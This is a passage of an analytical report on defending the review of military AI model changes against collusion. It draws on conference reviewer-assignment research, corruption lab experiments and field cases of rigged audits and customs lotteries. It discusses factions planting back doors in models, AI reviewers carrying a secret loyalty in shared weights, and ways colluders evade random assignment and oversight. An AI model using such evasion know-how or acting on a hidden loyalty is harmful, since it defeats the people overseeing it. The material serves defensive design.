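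Jecmen and colleagues considered letting organizers set a separate limit for every pair of reviewers on every paper. They proved that finding the best assignment is then NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that solves every large case in a reasonable time. The proof uses a classic problem, three-dimensional matching. In peer-review terms, each paper needs one reviewer from group X and one from group Y, only certain combinations are allowed, and nobody can review twice. Choosing a pair for one paper may use up reviewers whom other papers need, and the number of possibilities to check quickly becomes enormous.

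A ban on pairs from the same institution is much easier to handle, because institutions do not overlap. For each institution and paper, the linear program needs one extra limit so that the chances of assigning that institution's reviewers to the paper add up to no more than 1. The sampling step never lets this total pass the next whole number, so the paper gets at most one reviewer from the institution. Personal ties don't divide people into separate groups, since Ann may know Bob and Bob may know Carol even though Ann and Carol have never met.

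The ban barely lowered the total score in tests. With ICLR reviewers in groups of 15 and a 50% cap, it lowered the score no further than the cap alone did, and with only three large groups it still kept 99.1% of the score. The four-reviewer example shows how this can happen. If the top two reviewers work in the same laboratory, a different-organizations rule on its own lowers the best total from 1.7 to 1.4. Under a 50% cap, their chances of being assigned already add up to 1, so adding the rule doesn't lower the total further.

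However, the dataset didn't include reviewers' affiliations, so Jecmen and colleagues put reviewers into groups at random. Real expertise tends to cluster within organizations. If one agency employs nearly everyone who understands a particular kind of training data, requiring a reviewer from a second agency could mean using someone with much less expertise.

A ministry that reviews one change at a time need not worry about NP-hardness. Sixty reviewers form only 1,770 pairs, and a computer can list them all, remove the forbidden ones and draw from the rest. The problem becomes difficult when thousands of papers must be assigned at once to people with limited time, though even then it can be manageable. In *A Unified Framework for Scalable and Robust Paper Assignment*, Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) tried several methods on a synthetic conference with 20,000 papers. The slowest took nearly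 five hours and left no pairs of past co-authors reviewing the same paper. Their own method, which penalizes such pairs without banning them, took under 20 minutes and left 21 pairs.

### Randomized assignment in use

A cap can leave assignments less random than they could be. In *A One-Size-Fits-All Approach to Improving Randomness in Paper Assignment*, Xu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) give the example of three papers that each need one of three equally suitable reviewers. Under a 50% cap, the linear program may give each paper two possible reviewers at 50% each. Three possible reviewers at one-third each would match just as well and be harder to predict, but the program scores both options the same.

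Perturbed Maximization replaces *F*, the probability of a match, in the objective with a curve such as *F* − 0.1*F*². Adding probability to the same match then raises the total by less each time, so the program spreads probability across more matches. On bids from a 2015 conference on autonomous agents, this gave more varied assignments with no loss of quality and no increase in the highest probability. On the ICLR data, the highest probability rose by about 0.02.

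The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) used the 2020 algorithm at several of its conferences, but its 2025 conference used the ordinary predictable method. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, used the 2023 objective in 2024 and 2025.

For its 2026 conference, AAAI switched to the method of Cui and colleagues, which combines randomness with penalties for risky combinations. *Improving Robustness in Paper–Reviewer Assignment for AAAI 2026* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first round matched 22,495 papers with a pool of 24,854 reviewers and kept 97.2% of the best possible match quality. The ordinary method would have produced 950 cases of two people reviewing each other's papers after bidding on them, and the new one produced none. Pairs of past co-authors assigned to review the same paper fell from 1,028 to 158.

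These figures measure opportunities to collude, and nobody knows how much actual collusion the change prevented. Bids also still strongly influenced assignments. More than half of the 16,010 reviewers who had bid positively on at least one paper received only papers they had bid on. The caps can also be loose. In tests on synthetic and past conference data, Cui and colleagues set the cap at 90%, a limit that would do little to stop a faction that needs to succeed only once.

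### Looking for collusion in the bids

Random assignment matters partly because colluders are hard to catch. In *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding* (2024), Jecmen, Shah and colleagues planted artificial rings in two sets of bidding data, one mostly real and one synthetic, and ran fraud-detection algorithms on them. When ten colluders bid on all of each other's papers, the best algorithm's list of suspects overlapped with the true ring by only 31% on average. Rings that escaped detection got a member assigned to review up to 30% of their papers.

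Honest specialists also bid on each other's work because they share an interest, so a ministry would have to be careful with false alarms. An innocent pair of experts in a narrow field could look just like conspirators. Some algorithms found larger, tightly connected rings, but a faction planting a back door may need only two people.

Organizers have therefore turned to bans and punishment as well. In August, AAAI (2026) said it had received reports and evidence of people arranging reciprocal bids outside the conference system. For its 2027 conference, it barred reviewing swaps based on mutual bids from the main assignment runs, promised to audit any that arise later, and repeated that offenders risk multi-year bans. The program chairs of the International Conference on Machine Learning go further in one respect. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues warn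 that collusion on one paper can lead to the rejection of every submission by any of its authors, including those who knew nothing about it. This gives senior researchers a reason to watch their junior colleagues, but it could equally give them a reason to keep quiet about any collusion they find.

### Can colluders check up on each other?

*Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026) presents social media posts in which reviewers who are strangers offer to bid on each other's papers and give them high scores. It models these deals as a game with four stages. First, someone posts an offer. Second, the two partners exchange paper numbers, and whoever goes first risks giving evidence to an informer. Third, each partner privately decides whether to bid on the other's paper. Fourth, a partner who is assigned the other's paper decides whether to inflate the review.

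If two reviewers can trade friendly reviews only once, the deal should fail. Suppose an author gains 100 from a friendly review, and a reviewer loses 35 in effort and risk by writing one. The 100 depends entirely on what the partner writes, so a reviewer who writes an honest review instead saves 35 and loses nothing. Both can foresee this, so neither has a reason to bid or post an offer, even if a friendly review were worth 1,000.

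Xing and Brian argue that repetition keeps real deals alive. Authors always see the reviews of their own papers, deadlines recur every few months, and the recruitment group remembers who cheated. In their model a deal can last if

δ ≥ (*k* + *e*)/*b* + *c*/(ρ*b*).

Here δ is the weight a colluder gives to the next round, including the chance that the partnership survives until then. The value of a friendly review is *b*, the expected punishment for writing one is *k*, and the extra effort is *e*. The loss from using up a bid is *c*, and the chance that a bid wins the assignment is ρ. Random assignment lowers ρ, which makes the condition harder to meet.

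Random assignment also makes it harder for colluders to tell when a partner has broken their deal. An author can see a harsh review but not a bid, so if the partner never gets the paper, the author can't tell whether the partner bid and lost or never bid at all. The pair could agree to split up after several misses in a row, but a strict limit would break up loyal partners who were unlucky, and a lenient one would let a partner who never bids collect favours for years.

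Xing and Brian simulated a conference with 6,000 papers and 9,000 reviewers. The strongest attack combined camouflaged bids, rings in which each member helped the next, and manipulated text scores, and it secured the intended assignment 67.3% of the time. A 35% cap reduced this to 31.1% and kept 96.8% of the match quality for honest reviewers. Without the cap, colluders could police each other by splitting up after three, four or five misses. With the cap, no such limit would work, because it would have to be at least 6.19 misses to protect loyal partners but no more than 5.42 to deter shirkers.

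That result holds only by a thin margin. The figures imply that colluders will accept a 10% chance of splitting up through bad luck alone. If they would accept 16%, a limit of five misses would work even with the cap. Xing and Brian also had to assume the size of the punishment and several other values that no conference publishes, and they put more weight on the direction of their results than on the exact numbers.

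Simple bans on reviewing swaps did less well in the simulation, reducing the strongest attack only from 67.3% to 66.5%. These bans miss rings of three, which contain no direct swap, and partners who return favours at different conferences. Average quality was also no help as a warning sign. When 5% of reviewers colluded, the strongest attack pushed out 70 honest papers, but mean quality in a similar test barely changed. A ministry that monitored only the average performance of its approved changes could similarly miss a captured pair of reviewers.

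### From papers to model changes

A ministry can improve on conferences immediately by not letting reviewers bid. It would still need expertise scores, which colluders can also manipulate. Hsieh, Raghunathan and Shah (2025), in *Vulnerability of Text-Matching in ML/AI Conference Reviewer Assignments to Collusions*, showed that authors and reviewers can exploit the text-matching software that produces these scores, even without bids. An office that neither submits nor reviews changes should therefore maintain the scores without relying on what reviewers report about themselves.

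Removing bids also removes most of the uncertainty that Xing and Brian hoped would divide colluders, because a reviewer in a pure lottery has no hidden bid to skip and the submitter can usually see whether the change went through. The lottery still discourages trading favours because partners rarely review each other's changes. In the earlier pool of 60, a partner has about a one in 30 chance of reviewing any given change. Suppose two engineers both submit and review changes, and use the payoffs above. A dishonest approval loses the reviewer 35 now, while continuing the pact is worth an average of (100 − 35)/30, or about 2.2, each time both submit a change. It takes about 16 such rounds to make up the loss, and longer if the second reviewer on each change is honest and refuses. Rotating people out of the pool before then would make the pact a net loss on average.

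None of this deters the committed believers described in the previous section, who want the change itself and need no repayment. They have no bargain to enforce and no reason to check on each other, so random assignment helps against them only by making it less likely that two of them review the same change.

Military models also need much tighter limits, because one bad approval could reach every copy of a model. A conference can tolerate a 31% success rate for its worst cheats because the damage is a few undeserved acceptances. The two-person rule lowers the rate, since the faction needs both reviewers. But if each of two particular accomplices had an independent 35% chance of selection, both would be selected about 12% of the time, which is still far too high.

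Lower caps need more people of similar ability, which secret programmes may not have. One compromise is to always use the best expert and draw only the partner at random. In the four-reviewer example, this gives an expected total of about 1.47 and an average miss rate of 4.3%, much better than drawing both at random. But the faction then knows one of the two reviewers in advance. If it wins over the expert and one other person, the chance that both are assigned to the same change is one in three, compared with one in six when all pairs are equally likely.

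## Laboratory experiments on paired decisions, rotation and choice of partner

The calculations so far rest on assumptions about how people behave. Economists have tested some of these in laboratory games, mostly with students playing for small sums. In most of the games, a briber offers money to an official, who can return the favour at the public's expense. The briber is like an engineer who submits a bad change, and the official is like a reviewer. Only a few games have two officials who must both agree, as a two-person rule requires.

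### Does a second official reduce corruption?

If two officials decide independently and both must agree, adding the second can only reduce corruption. Officials who would each do a corrupt favour 25% of the time would both agree to it about 6% of the time. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested this on 192 participants in Munich and found that pairs were more corrupt than single officials. (The four-eyes principle is a common name for a two-person rule in business and government.)

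In each round a briber and an official had 12 units of money each. The briber could offer some to the official, and the experimenter tripled whatever the official accepted. The official could then do nothing, or do a favour that gave the briber 16 units, cost the official 4 and cost the public 24. Other participants or the charity Doctors Without Borders played the part of the public. After a bribe of 5, the briber and the official ended with 23 units each if the official did the favour, but the official ended with 27 if he or she did nothing. The same people played together for ten rounds, so an official who did the favour could hope for more bribes.

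Single officials completed 25% of the possible corrupt deals. Pairs completed 47% when each official received the full tripled bribe, and 42% when they split it. Splitting the bribe may have deterred a few officials, but the evidence for that difference is weak. Bribers partly made up for the split by raising their average offer from 3.58 to 4.15 units.

Much of the increase came from pairs who disagreed at first but went on to approve the corrupt deal. The two officials first voted separately. If their votes differed, each saw the other's choice and they voted again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute, and after that either could still block the deal. Among pairs in which each official received the full bribe, the first votes differed in about 32% of cases, and 73% of those cases ended in a corrupt deal. If the first votes had been final, just under 24% of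 deals would have gone through, about the same as with single officials. People might have voted differently if they had known there was no second vote, but the veto did little to stop corrupt deals once the officials knew that they disagreed.

The messages may explain this, since about 56% of the statements argued for a way to get more money out of the briber and only 12% mentioned the harm to others. When somebody mentioned the harm, an argument about money usually followed, and 82% of those exchanges ended in a corrupt deal. Pairs also bargained better than individuals. They were much more likely to return the favour for a large bribe and slightly less likely to do so for a small one, so bribers learned to pay more.

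*Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (Bühren, Li and colleagues, 2015) also found that groups in both China and Germany were more corrupt than individuals, whether offering bribes or taking them. German women, however, behaved more honestly in groups than alone. The replication data (Li, Bühren and Frank, 2015) cover 504 students at Kassel and Nankai universities. The three members of each group could talk to each other and had to agree on a decision.

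Two later experiments had more favorable results for the two-person rule. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, required two people on the briber's side to consent before a bribe was sent. This made no difference in a single round but reduced bribes when the game was repeated. Fan, Ying and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Intermediaries Affect the Effectiveness of the Four-Eyes-Principle?*, found that the rule significantly reduced corruption because it made the outcome less certain. The benefit disappeared when the game included go-betweens who knew the smallest bribe the official would take. A faction with a friend in the office that manages reviewers would have a similar advantage.

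### Talking, splitting the bribe and sharing the blame

The groups that became more corrupt could talk to each other, whereas Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch's pairs could not. The games also differed in other ways, so the comparison alone cannot show that talking was the cause. Horten (2018) tried to isolate the effect of talking in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*. The study is relevant but weak evidence. It was a student's seminar project with 177 participants, who received snacks instead of money, and the harm to society consisted of tearing up a blank sheet of paper.

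A firm could offer a bribe to two officials, and the bribe worked only if both accepted. Some pairs could chat for 30 seconds first. Individual officials accepted about as often with chat (52%) as without it (50%), but the share of bribes that both accepted, and that therefore succeeded, rose from 25% to 41%. Under the correlation formula in the theory section, 25% is the expected rate for two independent officials who each accept half the time, while 41% corresponds to a correlation of a little under 0.6. Chat also made officials more likely to refuse together, so it seems to have made them agree more often rather than made them greedier.

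The effect of sharing blame is harder to isolate. In Schikora's pairs with full bribes, about 40% of the officials' first votes favoured the corrupt deal, compared with 25% of decisions by officials acting alone. Officials may feel less guilty about a corrupt deal when a partner has to agree to it. But these officials had often made corrupt deals together in earlier rounds, which could explain the difference just as well. Schikora also suggested that bribers paid more to officials who split a bribe because each official still bore the full moral burden, which would mean that sharing the decision did not reduce guilt.

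The effect of discussion gives a ministry another reason to have reviewers record their verdicts before seeing each other's. A split verdict should go to somebody outside the pair, because telling the two reviewers to reach agreement encourages the one who wants the change to press the other to accept it. The drawback is that honest reviewers often catch each other's mistakes by talking, but they can still do so after both verdicts are on record, provided that a refusal stands until a third person has heard the reasons for it.

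### Changing the official

*Staff Rotation* (Abbink, 1999) is the best-known laboratory test of rotation. The German government had recently told its ministries to rotate staff in sensitive posts, and Abbink tested whether this would reduce bribery. Participants played a bribery game for 30 rounds, with payoffs in an invented currency, the taler.

A firm could offer an official between 1 and 9 talers, and making the offer cost it another 2. If the official accepted, the experimenter tripled the bribe, and a lottery gave a 0.3% chance of disqualifying both players and wiping out all their earnings. A player who took part in a bribe in every round would face a total risk of about 9%. The official then chose between an honest decision, which paid each of them 36 talers, and a corrupt one, which paid the firm 56 and the official 30 but took 3 talers from each of the 16 other participants.

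Suppose the firm pays the official 6 talers. If the official makes the corrupt decision, both end the round with 48 talers. If the official takes the bribe and decides honestly, the official ends with 54. Returning the favour therefore costs the official 6 talers now, but another round of the same deal is worth 12 talers more than an honest round without a bribe. This gives the official a good reason to return the favour if the partner is fixed and will stop paying after a betrayal. The official has no such reason when paired with a stranger, so the firm has little reason to pay.

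Abbink compared 18 fixed pairs with 54 participants whom the software re-matched at random every round.

| | Fixed pairs | Re-matched every round |
|---|---|---|
| Average bribe offered | 2.93 talers | 1.65 talers |
| Rounds with a corrupt decision | 43.3% | 14.3% |

Staff rotation reduced bribes by 44% and corrupt decisions by 67%. Corrupt decisions fell further because officials who received a bribe also returned the favour less often. They did not become noticeably more likely to refuse the money, but many took it and decided honestly. The later journal version, *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy* (Abbink, 2004), reached the same conclusion.

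The data for the fixed pairs came from an earlier experiment by Abbink, Irlenbusch and Renner (1999). There, harm to other people had no apparent effect on bribery, but a small risk of disqualification significantly reduced it. If reviewers behave similarly, reminding them how dangerous a poisoned model could be may deter bribery less than a believable threat of losing their jobs.

Rotation in Abbink's experiment was more thorough than a ministry could manage. Players were anonymous, so nobody could recognize a partner from an earlier round. Each firm met only three officials, in random order, but the players did not know this. A team of six military engineers would know who was reviewing whom and could keep track of favours however often their manager reshuffled them. Abbink also pointed out that the experiment left out the drawbacks of rotation, such as extra training and officials who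 know less about their cases.

In later experiments, rotation reduced corruption among officials more consistently than it reduced bribery by firms. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren, 2020), officials in both countries returned favours less often when they faced strangers. German firms expected this and offered fewer and smaller bribes, but Chinese firms did not significantly reduce theirs. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) studied officials who had committed to reciprocating any bribe they accepted. Rotation did not change the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer corrupt decisions.

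A ministry that introduces rotation should not expect people to stop approaching its reviewers. The number of approaches reviewers report would be a poor measure of whether rotation works, because it could stay the same while fewer approaches succeed.

These experiments all rotate the official whom a briber meets. The nearest equivalent in a model pipeline is changing which reviewers handle a particular engineer's work. The experiments do not test whether pairing reviewers with new partners makes them less likely to collude with each other.

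### Keeping or leaving a dishonest partner

Games in which two equals cheat together come closer to that question. Ori Weisel and Shaul Shalvi devised the standard one in 2015. One player rolls a die and reports the number, then the other does the same, and both earn money if the reports match. Andrighetto, Angelovski and colleagues (2024), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in the Villain's Dilemma*, note that Weisel and Shalvi's pairs reported far more matches than expected by chance and lied more than people working alone. They also draw on a 2021 meta-analysis by Leib and colleagues, which offers little help with screening because the only personal traits it had evidence on were age and gender. It found that women and all-women groups were slightly more honest.

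Gross, Leib and colleagues (2018), in *Ethical Free Riding*, used a version of this game to test what happens when people can leave their partners. They recruited 372 participants in Amsterdam, who played 30 rounds in blocks of three. The player who reports first is called the opener here, and the other the matcher. If their reports matched, each earned half the reported number in euros, so two sixes paid €3 each. An honest pair could expect about €0.29 each per round. The experimenters could see the real rolls and deducted any dishonest gains from a donation to charity.

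Some participants kept the same partner throughout, some had to change partners after every block, and others could choose whether to stay or switch. Liars who had this choice looked for other liars. When both partners lied, they asked to separate only 3.5% of the time.

The honest participants' behavior is more worrying. Honest openers asked to leave 46% of the time when their partner had matched none of their three reports, but only 11% when the partner had matched all three. An honest partner would match all three less than once in 200 tries, so these openers had good reason to suspect a liar, but most stayed. Gross and colleagues called this ethical free riding. Among participants with a free choice, 29% were mainly honest, and nearly two-thirds of those preferred a lying partner to an honest one. That leaves about one participant in ten who told the truth and also tended to leave liars.

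A two-person rule needs reviewers who are honest themselves and who refuse to go along with a partner's dishonesty, even when going along is comfortable. Honest matchers, whose reports decided whether the pair got paid, showed no preference for liars. But they had less to gain from a lying partner than honest openers did. A lying matcher raised an honest opener's expected bonus about sixfold, whereas a lying opener raised an honest matcher's by only 72%. The money may therefore explain the difference in behaviour between openers and matchers more than the responsibility does.

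Forcing people to change partners made their lies less coordinated, as the results for the three groups show.

| Partner rule | Blocks in which both were honest | Lies that earned the maximum | Average gain from lying, per pair and block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same partner throughout | 4.6% | 38% | €12.08 |
| Free to ask for a new partner | 14.5% | 31% | €10.79 |
| New partner every three rounds | 9.9% | 9% | €10.23 |

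Forced changes of partner also stopped dishonesty from spreading. Participants who stayed with one partner were 39% more likely to lie after the partner had lied than after the partner had been honest, while those who were forced to change were 8% less likely. However, the total gains from lying did not differ significantly between the groups, presumably because new partners still matched each other's reports, but on lower numbers.

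How well rotation worked depends on what the cheats want. A company worried about padded expenses would care about the total, which hardly fell. A faction that wants a back door in a model needs two people to collude fully at least once, so the drop from 38% to 9% seems more relevant to that threat. Letting reviewers pick their partners looks bad on either measure, because dishonest reviewers would find each other and many honest ones would not object.

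### Can cheats trust each other?

In these die-rolling games, a liar has no reason to betray another liar, but Andrighetto and colleagues added one. They had 378 students in Rome play 30 rounds in groups of six. Each player could stay out for a small fixed payment or enter and rank the others as partners. As before, matching reports paid both players the reported number. But if the second player reported exactly one less than the first, the second took both amounts and the first got nothing. If the first player reported 6, the second could earn 6 by matching or 11 by betraying the first and reporting 5.

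The outcome depended heavily on what players knew about each other. When everyone could see what each member of the group had last reported, both players reported a six in 39% of interactions, and the second player betrayed the first in 31%. When players saw only their current partner's last report, both reported a six in 9% to 12% of interactions, and betrayal rose to 37% to 39%. By chance, the groups in which everyone's last report was visible contained more people who had taken part in many experiments, but the result held after the researchers controlled for this.

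A public record of who approved what would therefore help a faction find dependable accomplices. But investigators need that record, and the theory section's argument depends on it to stop people from resubmitting rejected changes. A reasonable compromise would be to give an audit office the full history and show reviewers only what they need for the change in front of them.

Participants who had cheated more when playing alone were more likely to betray a partner later. This is reassuring if the threat comes from self-interested people, who would be right to distrust each other, but less so if it comes from a faction whose members are loyal to each other and dishonest only towards outsiders.

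### From students to officers

Participants in the Munich, Amsterdam and Rome experiments earned on average between about €14 and €19. Nobody's career was at stake, and the instructions in Munich and in Abbink's study did not mention bribery. Students may cheat in such games because cheating seems harmless. Officers who have sworn an oath and passed a security check might behave much better when they know that a change could sabotage a weapon. The corruption rates in these studies are therefore useless as estimates for a military review office. Comparisons between procedures are more likely to carry over, but each one needs its own argument for why it would.

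The argument for rotation is weakest for the most dangerous reviewers, those who would collude because they believe in a cause. Officials in Abbink's experiment did fewer favours under rotation because they could not count on a stranger to pay them again. Committed believers don't need to be paid, so the two-thirds fall in corrupt decisions does not show how they would respond.

The finding about discussion may carry over better. A committed officer has stronger arguments than a student trying to earn a few more euros, and can appeal to patriotism, friendship or fear. The officer may also outrank the other reviewer, whereas participants in these games were anonymous equals who never had to refuse a superior they would see again. If anonymous strangers often give up their veto after a minute of typing, it would be unwise to assume that a captain will keep refusing a colonel through an afternoon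 of discussion.

### When a reviewer is an AI model

A ministry short of experts may want an AI model to act as one or both of the two reviewers. Even without bribery, a model that sees another's approval may follow it, so it would be sensible to hide each AI reviewer's work from the other until both have given a verdict.

Two copies of one model should not count as two reviewers. In the theory section's example, two independent reviewers who each missed 10% of bad changes together missed 1%, but two copies of a model that always make the same mistakes would still miss 10%. In practice, copies can give different answers because of chance or different instructions, so a second copy may catch some mistakes. It will not reliably catch a secret loyalty, because both copies have the same weights and therefore the same loyalty. Anyone who can alter those weights can control both approvals.

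Using models from different companies helps, but less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If the correlation between two reviewers' misses were 0.5, the pair in the example would miss 5.5% of bad changes, midway between 10% for one reviewer and 1% for two independent ones.

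When a person is paired with a model, whoever controls the model's weights and instructions in effect holds the second approval. If that is the engineer who submitted the change or the human reviewer's commander, requiring a second approval adds little protection against collusion. It is safer to let a model raise objections that people must answer, while still requiring two people to approve.

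## Field studies of random assignment and rotation

In Abbink's rotation experiment, nobody could bribe the person who ran the matching software. In real offices, the person who assigns reviewers can be bribed, and careers, friendships and superiors can also influence decisions. Field studies of pollution audits, town budgets, customs and bank lending show how well lotteries and rotation work under these conditions. In most of them, one inspector or auditor makes the judgement alone, so they offer better evidence on ties between a reviewer and a submitter than on collusion between two reviewers.

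### A lottery with better pay and re-checks

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential for pollution must submit a yearly audit. They used to choose and pay the auditors themselves, and could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, often less than the cost of taking the readings. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment, run with the state regulator, in which 233 of 473 plants got a new system and the other 240 kept the old one.

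Under the new system, the researchers drew each plant's auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, nearly twice the average of 24,000 that the other plants reported paying. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year the fee depended on accuracy, ranging from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

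Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. The table shows how readings of particulates (soot and dust from boilers) changed. Auditors tended to report these readings as just below the limit.

| Share of readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings | 73% | 39% |
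| Independent re-checks | 19% | 14% |

The plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the dirtiest plants cut back. But the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one. This suggests that a ministry that cannot replace its reviewers could still get more honest reviews from them by changing the rules.

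The trial cannot show how much the lottery contributed, because all the treated plants got the whole package. Duflo and colleagues argued that the parts depend on each other. An auditor drawn at random will still skip the readings if the fee does not cover them, and a well-paid auditor may still take a bribe if nobody re-checks the work. Some evidence suggests that money mattered separately. Auditors' reported pollution levels rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, though the researchers did not randomize its timing.

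The old system already had a rotation rule that barred an audit firm from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row. The audits were still corrupt, presumably because the plant could pick an equally lenient successor. Rotation is unlikely to achieve much if the submitter chooses the next reviewer.

*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a report by the same researchers for the trial's funder, describes a second experiment that roughly doubled government inspections, from two to four a year. Inspectors cited more violations, but pollution did not fall significantly in the preliminary results. The researchers attributed this to the several steps that remain between an inspection and a penalty.

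A ministry could copy the re-checks by having a separate team repeat a random 20% of reviews. If a captured pair approved ten bad changes, there would be an 89% chance that at least one was re-checked. But a faction that needs only one bad change would face a 20% chance of a re-check, and the second team might miss the fault too, because finding a back door is much harder than repeating a pollution reading. For the most dangerous changes, the ministry would need to re-check every approval.

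### A lottery for town auditors

Italy provides a better test of random assignment, because it introduced a lottery without Gujarat's bonuses or re-checks. Mayors and councils used to choose the auditors who oversaw their towns' budgets. Under a 2011 law, the local office of the Interior Ministry instead draws auditors at random from a regional list, in public. Existing auditors served out their three-year terms, which ended at different times, so researchers could compare towns that had switched with towns that had not.

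The lottery sharply reduced auditors' personal ties to the towns they audited. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, found that the share of auditors living in the town they audited fell from 31% to less than 1%. Reappointments fell from 57% to 1%, and the share of auditors with the same surname as a local politician fell from 7% to 1%.

The reform's effect on the towns' finances is less clear. Vannutelli found that budget surpluses rose by 8% and spending on debt repayment by 9%, largely because towns collected more property tax from people who had been avoiding it. Barone, Conti and colleagues (2020) studied the same reform in *Auditors’ Conflict of Interest* and found that reported surpluses fell and signs of financial distress increased. They concluded that the new auditors did not hide bad news as the old ones had. To test this, they checked whether the first digits of figures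 in the accounts followed the pattern usual in honest data. The accounts moved closer to that pattern in central and southern Italy, but not in the country as a whole.

Both explanations are plausible, but Vannutelli's comparison seems somewhat more reliable because it excludes regions that set their own fiscal rules and compares each town only with towns that had not yet switched. Still, two careful studies of the same reform disagree about whether surpluses rose or fell, so neither supports a confident estimate of what a lottery would do elsewhere.

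Italy's switch to random assignment also ended reappointment, so auditors no longer had to please a mayor to keep the job. The reform's effects may therefore not come from random assignment alone. Vannutelli found some evidence for this, as the effects were larger in towns where the last auditor had been in a first term and could still have hoped for a second.

The Italian procedure has a loophole that a ministry should avoid. Officials draw three names for each post, and if the first person declines, the next one takes over. Suppose a fifth of the pool belongs to a faction that can persuade or frighten everyone else into declining. The faction's chance of filling the post rises from 20% to about 49%, the chance that at least one of the three names belongs to it. Reviewers who decline should therefore have to explain why to an office outside their own chain of command, and that office should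 look for patterns in who declines.

The lottery also met opposition. In 2019, according to Vannutelli, large towns won back the right to choose the head of their audit committees. A faction with political influence might find it easier to change the rule than to get around the random draw.

### Detecting a rigged lottery

At Toamasina, Madagascar's main port, customs software was supposed to send each import declaration to the active inspector with the shortest queue, which in effect made the choice random. Some customs staff were selling ways around this rule. *Corruption in Customs* (Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues, 2021) examined records from 2015 to 2018 and found that certain brokers, the agents who file declarations for importers, were paired with certain inspectors far more often than random assignment would produce.

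Their test starts from each inspector's share of all the port's declarations. An inspector who handles 6% of the total should handle about 6% of each broker's declarations too. For any inspector and broker,

excess share = inspector's share of that broker's declarations − inspector's share of all declarations.

Some brokers and inspectors will be paired unusually often by chance. The port had about 16 inspectors, and a typical broker filed 173 declarations in half a year. If all the inspectors worked at the same speed, each would get about 11 of that broker's declarations, and the chance of a given inspector getting 20 or more would be below 1%. Real inspectors work at different speeds, so the researchers simulated thousands of honest lotteries using a range of plausible speeds. They flagged a pair only if, for at least 99% of the speeds they tried, it met more often than in 99% of the simulated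 lotteries.

Flagged pairs handled 10.3% of declarations. A second method, which allowed for the day of the week and the type of goods, gave 10.1%.

A flag does not prove corruption, because the port had more than 700 possible inspector–broker pairs and a 1% threshold would flag about seven innocent ones every half-year. Chalendard and colleagues therefore looked for signs of favours. Declarations from brokers who met an inspector too often tended to have higher tax rates and suspiciously low declared prices. Inspectors should have examined these declarations more carefully, but they cleared them faster and recorded fraud less often. The test flagged nothing for imports that owed no tax, where nobody had much reason to rig the random assignment.

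The researchers estimated that, without the scheme, tax revenue would have been 26% higher on the flagged declarations and 3% higher for the port as a whole. Two inspectors accounted for 55% of the losses in a typical half-year. Rigging the draw gave the inspectors involved the most valuable declarations, which raised the average tax they collected and could make them look like top performers. A ministry that rewarded reviewers for handling many important changes could likewise mistake colluding reviewers for good ones.

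The researchers did not observe any bribes, but they concluded that brokers were paying IT staff, the port manager or both to get the inspector they wanted. An outside auditor noticed that someone was using the system's administrator account several times a day, when a few times a year would be normal, and that long queues formed outside the office of the head of IT. The port manager could also reassign declarations to cover for absent inspectors. These reassignments affected only 6% of declarations but made the pairings less random. A ministry will also need to replace reviewers who are ill, and it should test the replacements for excess pairings separately from the original draws.

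The test works best against people who trade favours regularly. If the earlier pool of 60 reviewers, which has 1,770 possible pairs, handles 200 changes a year, any given pair should meet about once in nine years. But with so many pairs, at least one would meet three times in a year by chance in about a third of years. Four meetings would be good grounds for an investigation, since a fair lottery would produce them in only about 1% of years. A faction that rigs a single draw leaves no pattern, so the ministry also has to make each draw hard to rig.

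### An outside operator and a way around it

After seeing early results, the head of Madagascar's customs service punished several inspectors, suspended the head of IT and handed the lottery to GasyNet, an outside company that already provided risk analysis. GasyNet began assigning inspectors with its own software on November 18, 2017, and the excess pairings almost vanished.

About four months later they returned. Customs IT staff had found a way to switch off the automatic message notifying GasyNet of each new declaration, so GasyNet could not assign inspectors to declarations filed while it was off. Staff withheld 1,275 of 17,736 declarations (7.2%), including some from brokers who happened to file during those periods. The withheld declarations went disproportionately to inspectors who, before the reform, had been paired with the same brokers more often than chance would predict. Among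 declarations that did reach GasyNet, there was hardly any excess pairing, and inspectors showed no sign of favouring the few brokers they met often by chance.

Withholding 7.2% of declarations from random assignment was enough to undo most of its benefit. Chalendard and colleagues roughly estimated that the port would have collected 2.6% more tax without this new form of cheating, compared with 3% more without the old one. The losses stayed high because the cheats needed to divert only the declarations worth cheating on. Similarly, a faction that wanted one bad change approved would have no reason to interfere with the random assignment of reviewers to other changes.

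A ministry can learn from this that a lottery needs an operator independent of the office whose work it assigns, and that someone has to check that every case enters it. GasyNet's software was not rigged, but it depended on customs to report each declaration. Anyone with both lists could have found the missing declarations by comparing those GasyNet had assigned with those that had cleared customs, yet the scheme seems to have gone on for about eight months before it was discovered.

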